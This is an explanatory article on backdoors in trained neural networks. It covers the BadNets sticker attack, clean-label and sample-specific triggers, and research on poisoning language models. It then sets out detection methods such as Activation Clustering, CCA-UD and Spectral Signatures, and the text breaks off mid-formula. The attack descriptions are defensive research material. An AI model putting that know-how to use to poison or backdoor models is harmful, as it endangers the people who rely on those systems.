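# Diagnosing backdoors in trained neural networks with explanations, activation clustering and topological analysis

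## What a backdoor is and what a diagnosis has to answer

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Because nobody writes down the rules the network follows or can simply read them from the weights, an attacker can hide behaviour in it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or other property that the attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. Much of the literature calls backdoors trojans.

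Few people build a neural network entirely by themselves. Most have a cloud company train it, download a trained network and adapt it, or gather training data from the web. Anyone who controls one of those steps can plant a backdoor, so the network's user has to find out whether someone did.

### The stop sign and the sticker

In the standard example of a backdoor, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. They started with an ordinary road-sign detector and 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They took stop-sign photographs from the training set, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on these together with the clean photographs. A training example altered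 in this way is called a poisoned sample. The target class is the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to triggered inputs, which here is speed limit.

Training pushes the weights towards values that fit all the labels at once. A poisoned photograph has the octagon, red paint and lettering of a stop sign but is labelled "speed limit", and only the yellow square distinguishes it from the clean stop signs. The weights that fit best therefore make the network predict "speed limit" when the square is present, even though the other features indicate "stop".

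The backdoor worked on 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker. The team also put a Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the backdoor can work outside the dataset, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

A customer who receives this network will normally test it on photographs held back from training, none of which has a yellow square on it, and accept it if enough of the answers are right. The backdoored network classified 89.3% of clean signs correctly on average, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and few customers would reject a network over a difference of 0.7 points. The drop was larger on clean speed limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in another version where the trigger was a picture of a bomb. But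 to notice this drop, the customer needs an honestly trained network for comparison, and a customer who could easily train one would have had less reason to use the supplier. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits with a fixed target digit, the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 points.

This is why papers on backdoors usually report two numbers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears, and its usual definition has a wrinkle, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write out as

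Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the network, T the operation that adds the trigger to an input x, y the true class and t the target class. The condition after the bar drops inputs that belong to the target class anyway. A speed limit sign with a sticker that comes out as "speed limit" is no evidence of anything.

In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) define one poisoning rate for the whole training set and another for a single class, and the two can differ a lot. If a training set has ten classes of 5,000 images each and an attacker adds 500 poisoned images, all labelled as the target class, poisoned images make up about 1% of the training set (500 of 50,500) but about 9% of the target class (500 of 5,500). The 9% rate is the relevant one for a method that searches each class separately.

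### Layers and activations

Accuracy tests see only what comes out of a network, and most attempts at diagnosis look further in. A network computes in layers. Each layer is a row of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for a given input, its activation; together a layer's activations form a vector. In the notation of Gu and colleagues,

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The network computes the vector of layer i by multiplying the previous layer's vector by the weights wᵢ, adding the constants bᵢ, and applying a simple non-linear function φ to each result. The input is a₀. One more multiplication and a normalising step turn the activations of the last hidden layer into the output, a probability for each class.

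Researchers often study that last hidden layer because it is so close to the output. The network labels both a stickered stop sign and a genuine speed limit sign "speed limit", so the final step must map both vectors to that label. The vectors can still be far apart, because the network relied on a yellow square in one case and on numerals in the other. Activation clustering, one of the early methods built on this idea, looks for that gap.

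In an early look inside backdoored networks, Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of one sign network's last convolutional layer, which lies shortly before the last hidden layer, over clean images and over images with the trigger sticker. Three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present, and the other neurons did not react to it. They had found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer of their digit network, but they found none in the first layer of the sign networks. They guessed that the sign networks have to build their sticker detector over several layers because signs appear at many sizes and angles. Whether or not that is right, the layers to inspect differed between two networks that the same team had backdoored by the same method.

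### Kinds of backdoor

The sticker attack is a dirty-label attack, which means the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples. This is crude because the wrong labels are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by how badly each label fitted its image. The set contained 100 poisoned images. About 20 of them were among the 300 worst fits, and a person looking through those 300 would see at once that the poisoned images were mislabeled.

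In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep labels that a human would agree with. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats clean-label attacks and attacks that change labels as the main families in the literature. Putting yellow squares on genuine speed limit signs, the obvious clean-label version of the sticker attack, would probably fail. When Turner and colleagues tried the equivalent, only one class passed 50% attack success even at 25% poisoning. The network can already classify those images from their content, so it can fit their labels without learning the trigger. Successful clean-label attacks also make the images themselves harder to recognise.

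Most published detection results concern dirty-label attacks, the cruder family. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against such attacks. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images.

Triggers also differ in whether they are fixed. The yellow square is fixed because the same pattern goes onto every image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, call an attack sample-specific if no two inputs receive the same trigger, and demonstrate one that adds faint noise computed separately for each image. They argue that the main defences of the time all depended on a fixed trigger. They were promoting their own attack, but the point is hard to dispute for defences that search for a single pattern that changes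 the model's prediction on every image, since the search will fail if no such pattern exists. A fixed trigger can also have no particular location. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describe triggers that tint the whole picture, like a sepia filter.

Gu and colleagues reported the speed-limit attack only for stop signs, but later experiments suggest that the yellow square might sometimes work on other signs, such as warning signs. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a traffic-sign network with images from one class, about 0.5% of the training data. The trigger then caused the network to assign 54.6% of images from all classes to the target class, and 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class. This suggests that the network had largely learned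 to associate the trigger with the target class independently of the rest of the image.

A source-specific backdoor lacks that route. Tang and colleagues also built one whose trigger worked on 97% of images from its source class but only 12.1% of those from other classes. The network has to combine the trigger with the ordinary features of the source class, so the activations of triggered images are much harder to tell from normal ones.

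Some backdoors have no single target class. In one of the digit networks of Gu and colleagues, the trigger made the network classify every digit as the next one up. A language model may have no classes at all. Its trigger can be a phrase, and the hidden behaviour can be a way of answering. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker therefore has to control a smaller share of a larger training set.

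### Five questions

"Finding a backdoor" can mean several things, and a method that does one of them may be no use for the others.

- Is this model backdoored?
- Which training samples are poisoned?
- Does this input carry a trigger?
- What is the trigger?
- Where in the network does the mechanism sit?

Surveys of the field tend to be structured around the questions about the model, the training samples and the input; *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) is a recent example. Researchers often refine the question about the model by asking which class the backdoor affects, and *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) makes this explicit.

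The first two questions can have different answers. The stickers that Turner and colleagues put on correctly labelled images left plenty of poison in the data but mostly failed to produce a working backdoor. Conversely, a clean dataset does not show that the network has no backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, point out that a client who rents training cannot trust the server to have used the dataset it claims.

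Knowing the trigger tells the model's owner more than any other single answer. Anyone who has the trigger can add it to clean images and measure the attack success rate, whereas a detector that flags the model without finding the trigger gives the owner only a score and no demonstration of the attack. Even a pattern that reliably flips the model's answers isn't proof that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues stress that honestly trained networks also make consistent mistakes, and that people can find inputs that fool them.

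The question about the mechanism matters most to someone who wants to repair the network, because disabling the neurons that respond to the trigger may not remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a harmless backdoor that makes English text continue in French or German. Many internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, yet disabling them often left the language switch intact. Recognising the trigger and producing the behaviour largely depended on different parts of the model.

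### Three situations of access

Which of these questions a defender can ask depends on what the defender has.

Someone who trains a network on data from elsewhere has the full training set, so they can run every example through the trained network and compare the activations of examples that share a label. Jia and colleagues place activation clustering in this setting, along with spectral signatures, a related statistical method.

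The customer in the road-sign story has a finished model and a few clean samples. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a developer must decide before deployment whether to use a model from an untrusted supplier, with a handful of clean inputs and no poisoned examples. The defender has to find evidence of a trigger using the model itself, and so has to assume something about what triggers look like. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the model assign inputs to that class, and NeuronInspect looks for oddities in heat maps, which score each part of an input by its influence on the output.

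The operator of a deployed model has to judge each input as it arrives, which in a car leaves very little time. But unlike the customer, the operator receives inputs containing the real trigger if an attacker uses the backdoor.

| Question | Full training data | Finished model, few clean samples | Deployed model receiving inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model backdoored? | Yes, after training on the data | Yes | Indirectly, if a triggered input arrives |
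| Which training samples are poisoned? | Yes | No | No |
| Does this input carry a trigger? | Yes, once the model is in use | Not yet, for lack of suspect inputs | Yes |
| What is the trigger? | Yes, from the poisoned samples | Only by reconstructing it | Yes, from an input caught carrying it |
| Where does the mechanism sit? | Yes, by comparing activations | Only with a candidate trigger | Yes, with a caught input and access to activations |

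Defenders also differ in their access to the network, independently of the distinctions in the table. White-box access, as Guo and colleagues use the term, lets the defender read weights and activations, while black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. Abad and colleagues also count the training data as part of white-box access. Some defences need only black-box access. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents one that finds and removes triggers in incoming images using only queries to the model. Methods that work on activations need white-box access.

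### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose a detector gives four backdoored networks scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean networks scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four backdoored networks (a true positive rate of 75%) and one of the five clean ones (a false positive rate of 20%). Some papers report the true negative rate instead, which is 80% here. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four backdoored networks but raises the false positive rate to 40%. At 0.75, the detector flags no clean networks but misses half of the backdoored ones.

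AUC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random backdoored network scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four backdoored and five clean networks here form 20 pairs. The backdoored networks at 0.9 and 0.8 score above all five clean ones, the one at 0.6 scores above four and the one at 0.3 scores above three. That makes 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. TrojAI's main score was originally cross-entropy, which penalises a confident wrong probability very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities to suit it, and the programme moved to AUC.

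An AUC of 0.85 is of little use to a buyer who cannot tolerate false alarms, because that buyer must set the threshold above 0.7 and will catch half the backdoors. None of these figures depends on how common backdoors are, which matters because test collections contain so many (roughly half the networks in TrojAI's have one). If the same detector screens 1,000 networks at the 0.5 threshold and 20 of them are backdoored, it will raise 15 correct alarms and 196 false ones at the same rates.

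## Clustering the activations of the training data

A defender who trains a network on somebody else's data has an advantage over others looking for a backdoor, because the training set contains any poisoned samples, including their trigger. To pick these samples out, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed using the network trained on the suspect data. They assume that the attacker can add samples to the training set and choose their labels, but can't control how the defender trains the network. Activation Clustering needs no trusted samples, whereas some earlier defences needed between 10,000 and 60,000 for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

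### Same label, different reasons

Activation Clustering relies on the difference between the activations of a stop sign with a sticker and those of a genuine speed limit sign, which get the same label for different reasons. Signs within a class also differ from one another, so the method only works if poisoned samples differ from clean ones more than clean ones differ among themselves. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The network still has to distinguish clean stop signs from clean speed limit signs, so it keeps their activations apart, and the activations of poisoned samples should be somewhere near those of the stop signs. Training doesn't require the network to separate a 30 sign from a 50 sign if both carry the label "speed limit".

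They tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. Because the method looks for two groups, it could easily have separated one clean digit from the others and missed the poison, but it sorted 99.9% of the samples correctly. When they plotted the activations, the poisoned samples lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from each other. They also used stop signs and speed limit signs to poison a class of warning signs, which ranged from pedestrian crossings to road dips, and the method made no mistakes.

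The argument depends on the poisoned samples coming from a different class than their label. In a clean-label attack on speed limit signs, the poisoned images really are speed limit signs, so only the trigger can set their activations apart. Latent separability is the general assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label have distinct activations, and later attacks showed that it can fail.

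### From activations to two clusters

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training sample through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group these vectors by label.
4. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers.
5. Split each group into two clusters.

The network is trained on the possibly poisoned data because its activations can reveal a trigger only after it has learned one. This network does not have to be deployed. On MNIST, detection was better with the last hidden layer alone than with earlier layers added. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly respond to simple features, which would add noise.

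The method reduces each vector to 10 numbers because distances become less informative in high dimensions, where near and far points are about equally far away. It uses independent component analysis, which rewrites the vectors as combinations of components that vary as independently of each other as possible. This worked better than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Using 6 or 14 components gave roughly the same results as using 10.

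The last step uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It aims to minimise the sum of the squared distances between points and their centres. With k = 2, the method is called 2-means.

On MNIST, the attacker added a small pattern of inverted pixels to the corner of some images and labeled each one as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, Activation Clustering correctly identified 99.97% of samples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for the same clustering applied to raw pixels.

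Accuracy is slightly misleading here because a detector that labeled every sample clean would be right 90% of the time. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of flagged samples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned samples that are flagged, so a detector that flags nothing scores zero. Activation Clustering had an F1 score of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering raw pixels. Clustering raw pixels did much better with 33% poison, reaching 90.8% accuracy, so the advantage of using activations was larger when poison was scarcer.

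The method also made no errors on traffic signs with 15% and 33% poison. The team could not test it at 10% or below because the network did not learn the backdoor.

### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

2-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class of zeros, so the defender needs a way to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three methods.

The retraining test, which they call exclusionary reclassification, removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and has it classify the removed samples. If the cluster contained the stickered stop signs, the new network has never seen the sticker paired with "speed limit" and should mostly answer "stop". Let l be the number of removed samples that get their own label back, and p the number that go to the most common other class. The defender calls the cluster poisoned if

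l / p < T

where T is a threshold, 1 by default. The most common other class is then the likely source of the poison.

The size test takes much less computation. If 10% of a class is poisoned and 2-means separates it properly, the clusters should hold about 10% and 90% of the samples. When the points are all clean and form a single cloud, 2-means tends to split them into clusters of similar size. The defender decides in advance the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and flags any cluster that holds a smaller share.

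The silhouette test measures whether two clusters describe the points well in the first place. In the documentation of scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, part of a widely used Python library, the score of a single point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score of the clustering is the average over all points, and it lies between −1 and 1. A point with a mean distance of 2 to its own cluster and 5 to the other scores 0.6. A point beside a cut through the middle of a single cloud has about the same distance to both halves and scores close to 0.

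Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. These seven include all the difficult cases:

| Class and share poisoned | l/p score, poisoned / clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0, 15% | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 2, 15% | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
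| Digit 4, 15% | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Digits 7 to 9 merged, 15% | 0.01 / 23.74 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| Speed limit signs, 15% | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs, 30% | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews, 10% | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

The retraining test works much better than the others. Across all ten classes, poisoned versions scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, so the default threshold of 1 separates them with a wide margin on both sides.

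The size test becomes unreliable when a class contains a lot of poisoned data. The clean 4s split 30/70 between the two clusters and the poisoned warning signs split 29/71, so cluster size alone can't distinguish them.

The silhouette test is the weakest. Seven of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more and no clean class scored above 0.11, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight poisoned classes without a false alarm. Lowering it to 0.10 would have also caught the poisoned 2s, but falsely flagged three clean classes. Chen and colleagues describe the poisoned classes as consistently scoring higher than their clean versions, but the warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison, so a defender could not have detected that poison by comparing silhouette scores with those of a clean copy.

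All these scores are low in absolute terms. A common rule of thumb is that a score under 0.25 means the data is barely clustered, but 2-means almost always put the poisoned and clean samples in different clusters. The gap between them probably lies along only one or two of the 10 components. The other components add about as much to *a* as to *b*, which pulls the score towards zero.

Retraining takes extra computation, and it can also fail to expose a poisoned cluster. It assumes that the removed cluster holds nearly all the poison. If half the stickered signs stay in the training data, the new network can learn the backdoor from them and label the removed signs "speed limit", which makes the cluster look clean. The cluster can also look clean after a clean-label attack, because the removed images carry correct labels and the new network is likely to give them those same labels. The experiments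 covered only poison with altered labels, and neither problem arose.

### A worked example: film reviews

A simple example is a network that sorts Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into positive and negative. Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews, labelled them negative and put them in the training set. The network learned to classify a positive review as negative whenever it ended with the signature.

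Activation Clustering split the reviews labelled negative into clusters of 4,798 and 479. The smaller cluster contains 9.1% of the class.

For the retraining test, the defender removes the 479 reviews, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed reviews. The new network classified 95% of them (about 455) as positive and 5% (about 24) as negative, so l/p is about 0.05. The paper reports 0.01, which doesn't match its percentages, but both values are far below 1. With the clean version of the data, the new network classified practically all the removed reviews as negative.

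On the size test, a 9/91 split looks suspicious to any defender who assumes that 10% or more of the data could be poisoned. The clean negative reviews split 44/56. The silhouette score was 0.30 with the poison and 0.07 without it, so all three tests give the same result.

None of this reveals the trigger, so Chen and colleagues ran a topic model on each cluster to find groups of words that tend to occur together. The model works on word stems, so some letters are missing. The larger cluster gave words such as "bad", "dull", "never" and "enough". The smaller one gave "good", "fun", "funni" and, at the head of both of its topics, "travelerthehors". One of its reviews reads "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse", although it was labeled negative. From this, a person can see that the labels are wrong and what trigger the attacker used.

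For images, the equivalent is a mosaic of small copies of every image in the cluster, or an average of them. The mosaic for one cluster of images labeled as speed limit signs showed stop signs with a note stuck to them.

This example is easy because the trigger is a made-up word that occurs nowhere else and never varies, and because the poisoned reviews mean the opposite of their labels. A topic model would help much less if the trigger were a common word or a style of writing.

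Once the defender knows which samples are poisoned, repair is fairly quick. On a digit network with 33% poison, the team gave the poisoned samples their true labels and continued training on those alone. This took 14 passes through the relabelled samples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train from scratch. Error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from between 31% and 35% for each class to 1.6% or less.

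### What the defender needs

Activation Clustering works only if the poisoned samples are among the points being clustered, so it cannot detect a backdoor from a downloaded model alone. A customer who receives a finished road-sign network can compute activations only for clean images, and 2-means would split those into two clusters of clean signs.

IBM released activation clustering in an open-source library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The documentation for the library's *art.defences.detector.poison* module lists the network, the training inputs and their labels as required. The implementation supports only k-means. It can choose the suspect cluster by size or by the distance between clusters, and it offers retraining as a further check. The documentation also includes a warning about the method's limitations.

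### Rare poison and common poison

The size of the poisoned group strongly affects how well 2-means can isolate it. The algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the total squared distance between points and their cluster centers, and a small group contributes little to that total even if it is far from the other points.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose that the activations of a class form a round cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, except that a share α of them, the poison, has its centre at a distance D from the centre of the clean samples. Splitting off the poison reduces the mean squared distance by α(1 − α)D². Cutting the whole cloud through the middle, at right angles to that split, reduces it by about 0.64σ² if the points follow a normal distribution. 2-means prefers the larger reduction, so it should find the poison only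 if

D > 0.8σ / √(α(1 − α))

The required distance is 1.7 standard deviations with 30% poison, 2.7 with 10%, and 5.1 with 2.5%. Real activations don't form round clouds, but the required distance should still grow as the proportion of poison falls.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, trained networks on MNIST with different shares of poison, using each digit in turn as the target class. They then computed an AUC over the samples in the target class. This AUC measures how well a method detects poisoned samples, not backdoored networks. With a small square trigger and altered labels, Activation Clustering had an AUC of 0.997 at 18.6% poison, but only 0.757 at 9.6% and 0.563 at 2.5%, which is close to chance.

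The figure for 9.6% is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect result that Chen and colleagues reported at 10% on the same digits. The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues took the poison from a single class each time, while Guo and colleagues took it from all nine other digits. If poisoned samples lie near their source class, poison from nine classes will be more spread out and harder for 2-means to group into one cluster.

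Guo and colleagues also tried the size test with a threshold tuned on clean data. It caught 9.9% of the poisoned samples at 5% poison, 39.5% at 9.6% and 79.2% at 13.4%. These are averages over ten target digits, and they are about what we would expect if the clustering worked almost perfectly for one, four and eight of the digits respectively and failed for the rest. If that is what happened, a defender with one dataset would catch either nearly all the poison or nearly none.

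Detection also fails when too much of the data is poisoned. At 35.9% poison, the AUC was 0.998, but the size test detected nothing because the poisoned cluster was too large to be flagged. At 55%, the AUC fell to 0.001, which means that the clustering separated the samples almost perfectly but the size rule flagged the wrong cluster.

2-means can find two groups, but deciding which one is the attack requires an assumption about attackers. Methods other than clustering need such assumptions too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a proof that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack.

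### Letting density set the number of clusters

Guo and colleagues designed CCA-UD to avoid fixing the number of clusters at two and treating the smaller cluster as the poisoned one. Like Activation Clustering, it needs the training data and white-box access to the trained network. It also needs a small set of clean samples from every class.

For each label, CCA-UD records the activations and reduces each vector to two numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when mapping high-dimensional data onto a plane. It then runs DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions. With the paper's settings, a point is a core point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.8. DBSCAN joins core points that are close enough to each other into a cluster, along with the points around them, and leaves the rest as outliers. It doesn't need the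 number of clusters in advance, and it can find a small cluster inside a very large class because it groups points by density, regardless of the cluster's share of the class.

Chen and colleagues had also tried DBSCAN but preferred k-means for its speed and accuracy. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and colleagues worked with at least 10% poison, mostly from one source, which suits 2-means, and they clustered in 10 dimensions rather than on a two-dimensional UMAP projection.

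A clean class may now come back in five pieces, so CCA-UD needs a test that does not depend on how many clusters there are or how large they are. It uses the network for this. For each cluster, it goes back to the full activation vectors and computes

β = r − m

where r is the average vector of the cluster, its centroid, and m is the average for clean samples with the same label. β is whatever the cluster has that ordinary members of the class lack. The method then adds β to the activations of clean samples from all the other classes, sets any negative values to zero, and passes the results through the remaining layers. The share of these samples that switch to the cluster's label is the misclassification ratio. If it is high enough, CCA-UD flags every sample in the cluster. It also flags the outliers, which are usually few.

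For example, a layer might have three neurons, the third of which responds to the trigger. If clean samples of the target class average (5, 4, 0) and a poisoned cluster averages (5, 4, 6), the difference β is (0, 0, 6). Adding β to a clean sample from another class, say (1, 7, 0), gives (1, 7, 6). The trigger neuron is now active, so the backdoored network will probably assign the target class. A cluster of unusual but clean samples might average (6, 3, 0), which makes β (1, −1, 0). Adding this β to the same sample from the other class gives (2, 6, 0), and the label is unlikely to change.

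When the labels are altered, β also contains the difference between the source and target classes, but Guo and colleagues argue that the trigger's contribution will usually still be enough to change the label.

This is a better kind of evidence than cluster size, because it shows that the difference between the cluster and the rest of its class can change the network's answers. The results on MNIST were correspondingly better:

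| Share of target class poisoned | Altered labels: Activation Clustering | Altered labels: CCA-UD | Clean labels: Activation Clustering | Clean labels: CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.949 | – | – |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 0.994 | – | – |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.999 | 0.528 | 0.972 |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.987 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.991 |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.996 |
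| 35.9% | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.996 |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 1.000 | – | – |

All figures are AUCs. The clean-label columns are based on few networks because only three to five of the ten attacks at each rate produced a working backdoor.

CCA-UD also outperformed Activation Clustering on other data. On German traffic signs, where the trigger was a faint wave across the whole image, the average AUC was 0.993 for CCA-UD and 0.897 for Activation Clustering. On pictures of clothes with a clean-label attack, the averages were 0.997 and 0.900. In a face recognition network with three triggers, each for a different target class, CCA-UD caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the clean ones in those classes.

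Guo and colleagues also compared CCA-UD with Cluster Impurity, an earlier method that uses a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters, blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the network's predictions change. Blurring removes a small square trigger, and with that trigger Cluster Impurity reached an average AUC of 0.964 on MNIST. Blurring has little effect on a trigger that gradually changes the brightness across the image, and with that one the AUC was 0.178. CCA-UD does not assume that blurring will remove the trigger, and its AUC on the same attack was 0.996.

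The paper's abstract goes further and says that CCA-UD always outperforms the state of the art, but "always" is too strong. In the clean-label attack on MNIST, CCA-UD averaged 0.981, slightly below two rival statistical methods, which averaged 0.984 and 0.990.

Guo and colleagues describe a poisoned cluster as one whose β misclassifies a large portion of clean samples, but they set the threshold by aiming for 5% false positives on clean data. On CIFAR-10 this gave a threshold of 2%, so the method would flag a cluster if only one clean sample in fifty switched to its label. For faces, the threshold was 5%, and the false positive rates on clean classes were only 0.3% and 0.2%, which suggests that clean clusters rarely made samples switch labels.

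The rate was higher on MNIST, where CCA-UD flagged 5.1% of the samples in entirely clean training sets, or about 3,000 of 60,000 digits. Anyone who treated each flagged sample as a sign of an attack would therefore find an attack in every dataset. A flagged cluster is a reason to inspect its images, as with the film reviews.

The lowest poisoning rate in these tests was 2.5% of one class, or about 154 poisoned images added to 6,000 clean ones. That is roughly 0.3% of the whole MNIST training set. Guo and colleagues counted only attacks with a success rate above 90%, and all their data were images. They leave language, generative models and newer image architectures to future work. The methods themselves would have to change for generative language models, because both start by grouping samples by class, and free text has no classes.

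## Statistical tests for a hidden subgroup in the activations

Activation Clustering and CCA-UD both divide a class into groups, then decide whether one of them is poisoned. A defender can also leave the class undivided and either score each sample by how much it differs from the rest or test whether the class looks like one population or two. Four well-known methods of this kind appeared between 2018 and 2022, and most of the progress came from detecting poison that the previous method missed.

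### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start as Activation Clustering does, by recording the activations of every training sample in a late layer of a network trained on the suspect data. Then, for each label, the defender

1. subtracts the mean activation vector of the class from each sample's vector,
2. finds the direction in which the centred vectors vary most,
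3. scores each sample by its squared position along that direction, and
4. removes the samples with the highest scores.

Finally, the defender trains a new network on the remaining data. The score of sample i is

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

where hᵢ is its activation vector, μ the mean for its label, and v a vector of length 1 in the direction of greatest variance. To find v, the defender stacks the centred vectors into a matrix, one per row, and takes its top right singular vector. Singular value decomposition, the standard algorithm for this, breaks a matrix down into directions ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for.

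Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the second responds to the yellow sticker. In a class of 100 images, the activations of 95 genuine speed limit signs average (5, 1) and those of 5 stickered stop signs average (5, 7), so μ is (5, 1.3). If little else varies, v points along the second neuron. A genuine sign at (6, 1) then scores 0.09 and a stickered one at (5, 7) scores 32.5.

Tran and colleagues expect the trigger to dominate the activations because it is a strong clue to the label. Training should strengthen the network's response to the trigger and so separate poisoned samples from the rest. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, even with the trigger in a fixed position.

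The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with triggers that were a single pixel or a small X or L. When 250 poisoned images were added to one class, the method left between 0 and 57 of them in the data. With 500 poisoned images, it left at most 7. In the case where 57 remained, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, and a network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. Another test merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" to make the clean images more varied, and the method still removed every poisoned car from that class.

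Spectral Signatures needs no clean samples, but the defender has to supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned ones. The method removes 1.5 times that number from every class, whether or not the class contains any poison. With a bound of 250, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Losing that many images is reasonable if the resulting network is clean, but the defender still can't tell from the removals whether there was an attack.

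The singular values of a class's activations might reveal a hidden subgroup. In one experiment, the largest singular value for clean bird images was only 7% above the second largest, and adding poisoned images raised this gap to 34%. For cats, the gap rose from 14% to 83%. However, these are only two classes, and Tran and colleagues did not turn the gap into a test.

### Latent separability, stated exactly

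Papers usually leave latent separability as a loose claim, but Tran and colleagues give a precise version for their own method. Let r be the poisoned share of the class. The two groups are spectrally separable if there is a cutoff t such that

P( |(h − μ) · v| > t ) < r for clean samples, and

P( |(h − μ) · v| < t ) < r for poisoned samples.

With 5% poison, this means fewer than 5% of the clean samples lie beyond the cutoff and fewer than 5% of the poisoned ones lie within it. The definition refers to one direction, v, which the defender can compute without knowing which samples are poisoned. Two groups can be far apart in activation space and still not meet the definition if they are separated along a different direction.

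Tran and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees separability. If the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction, it is enough that

D² ≥ 6σ² / r

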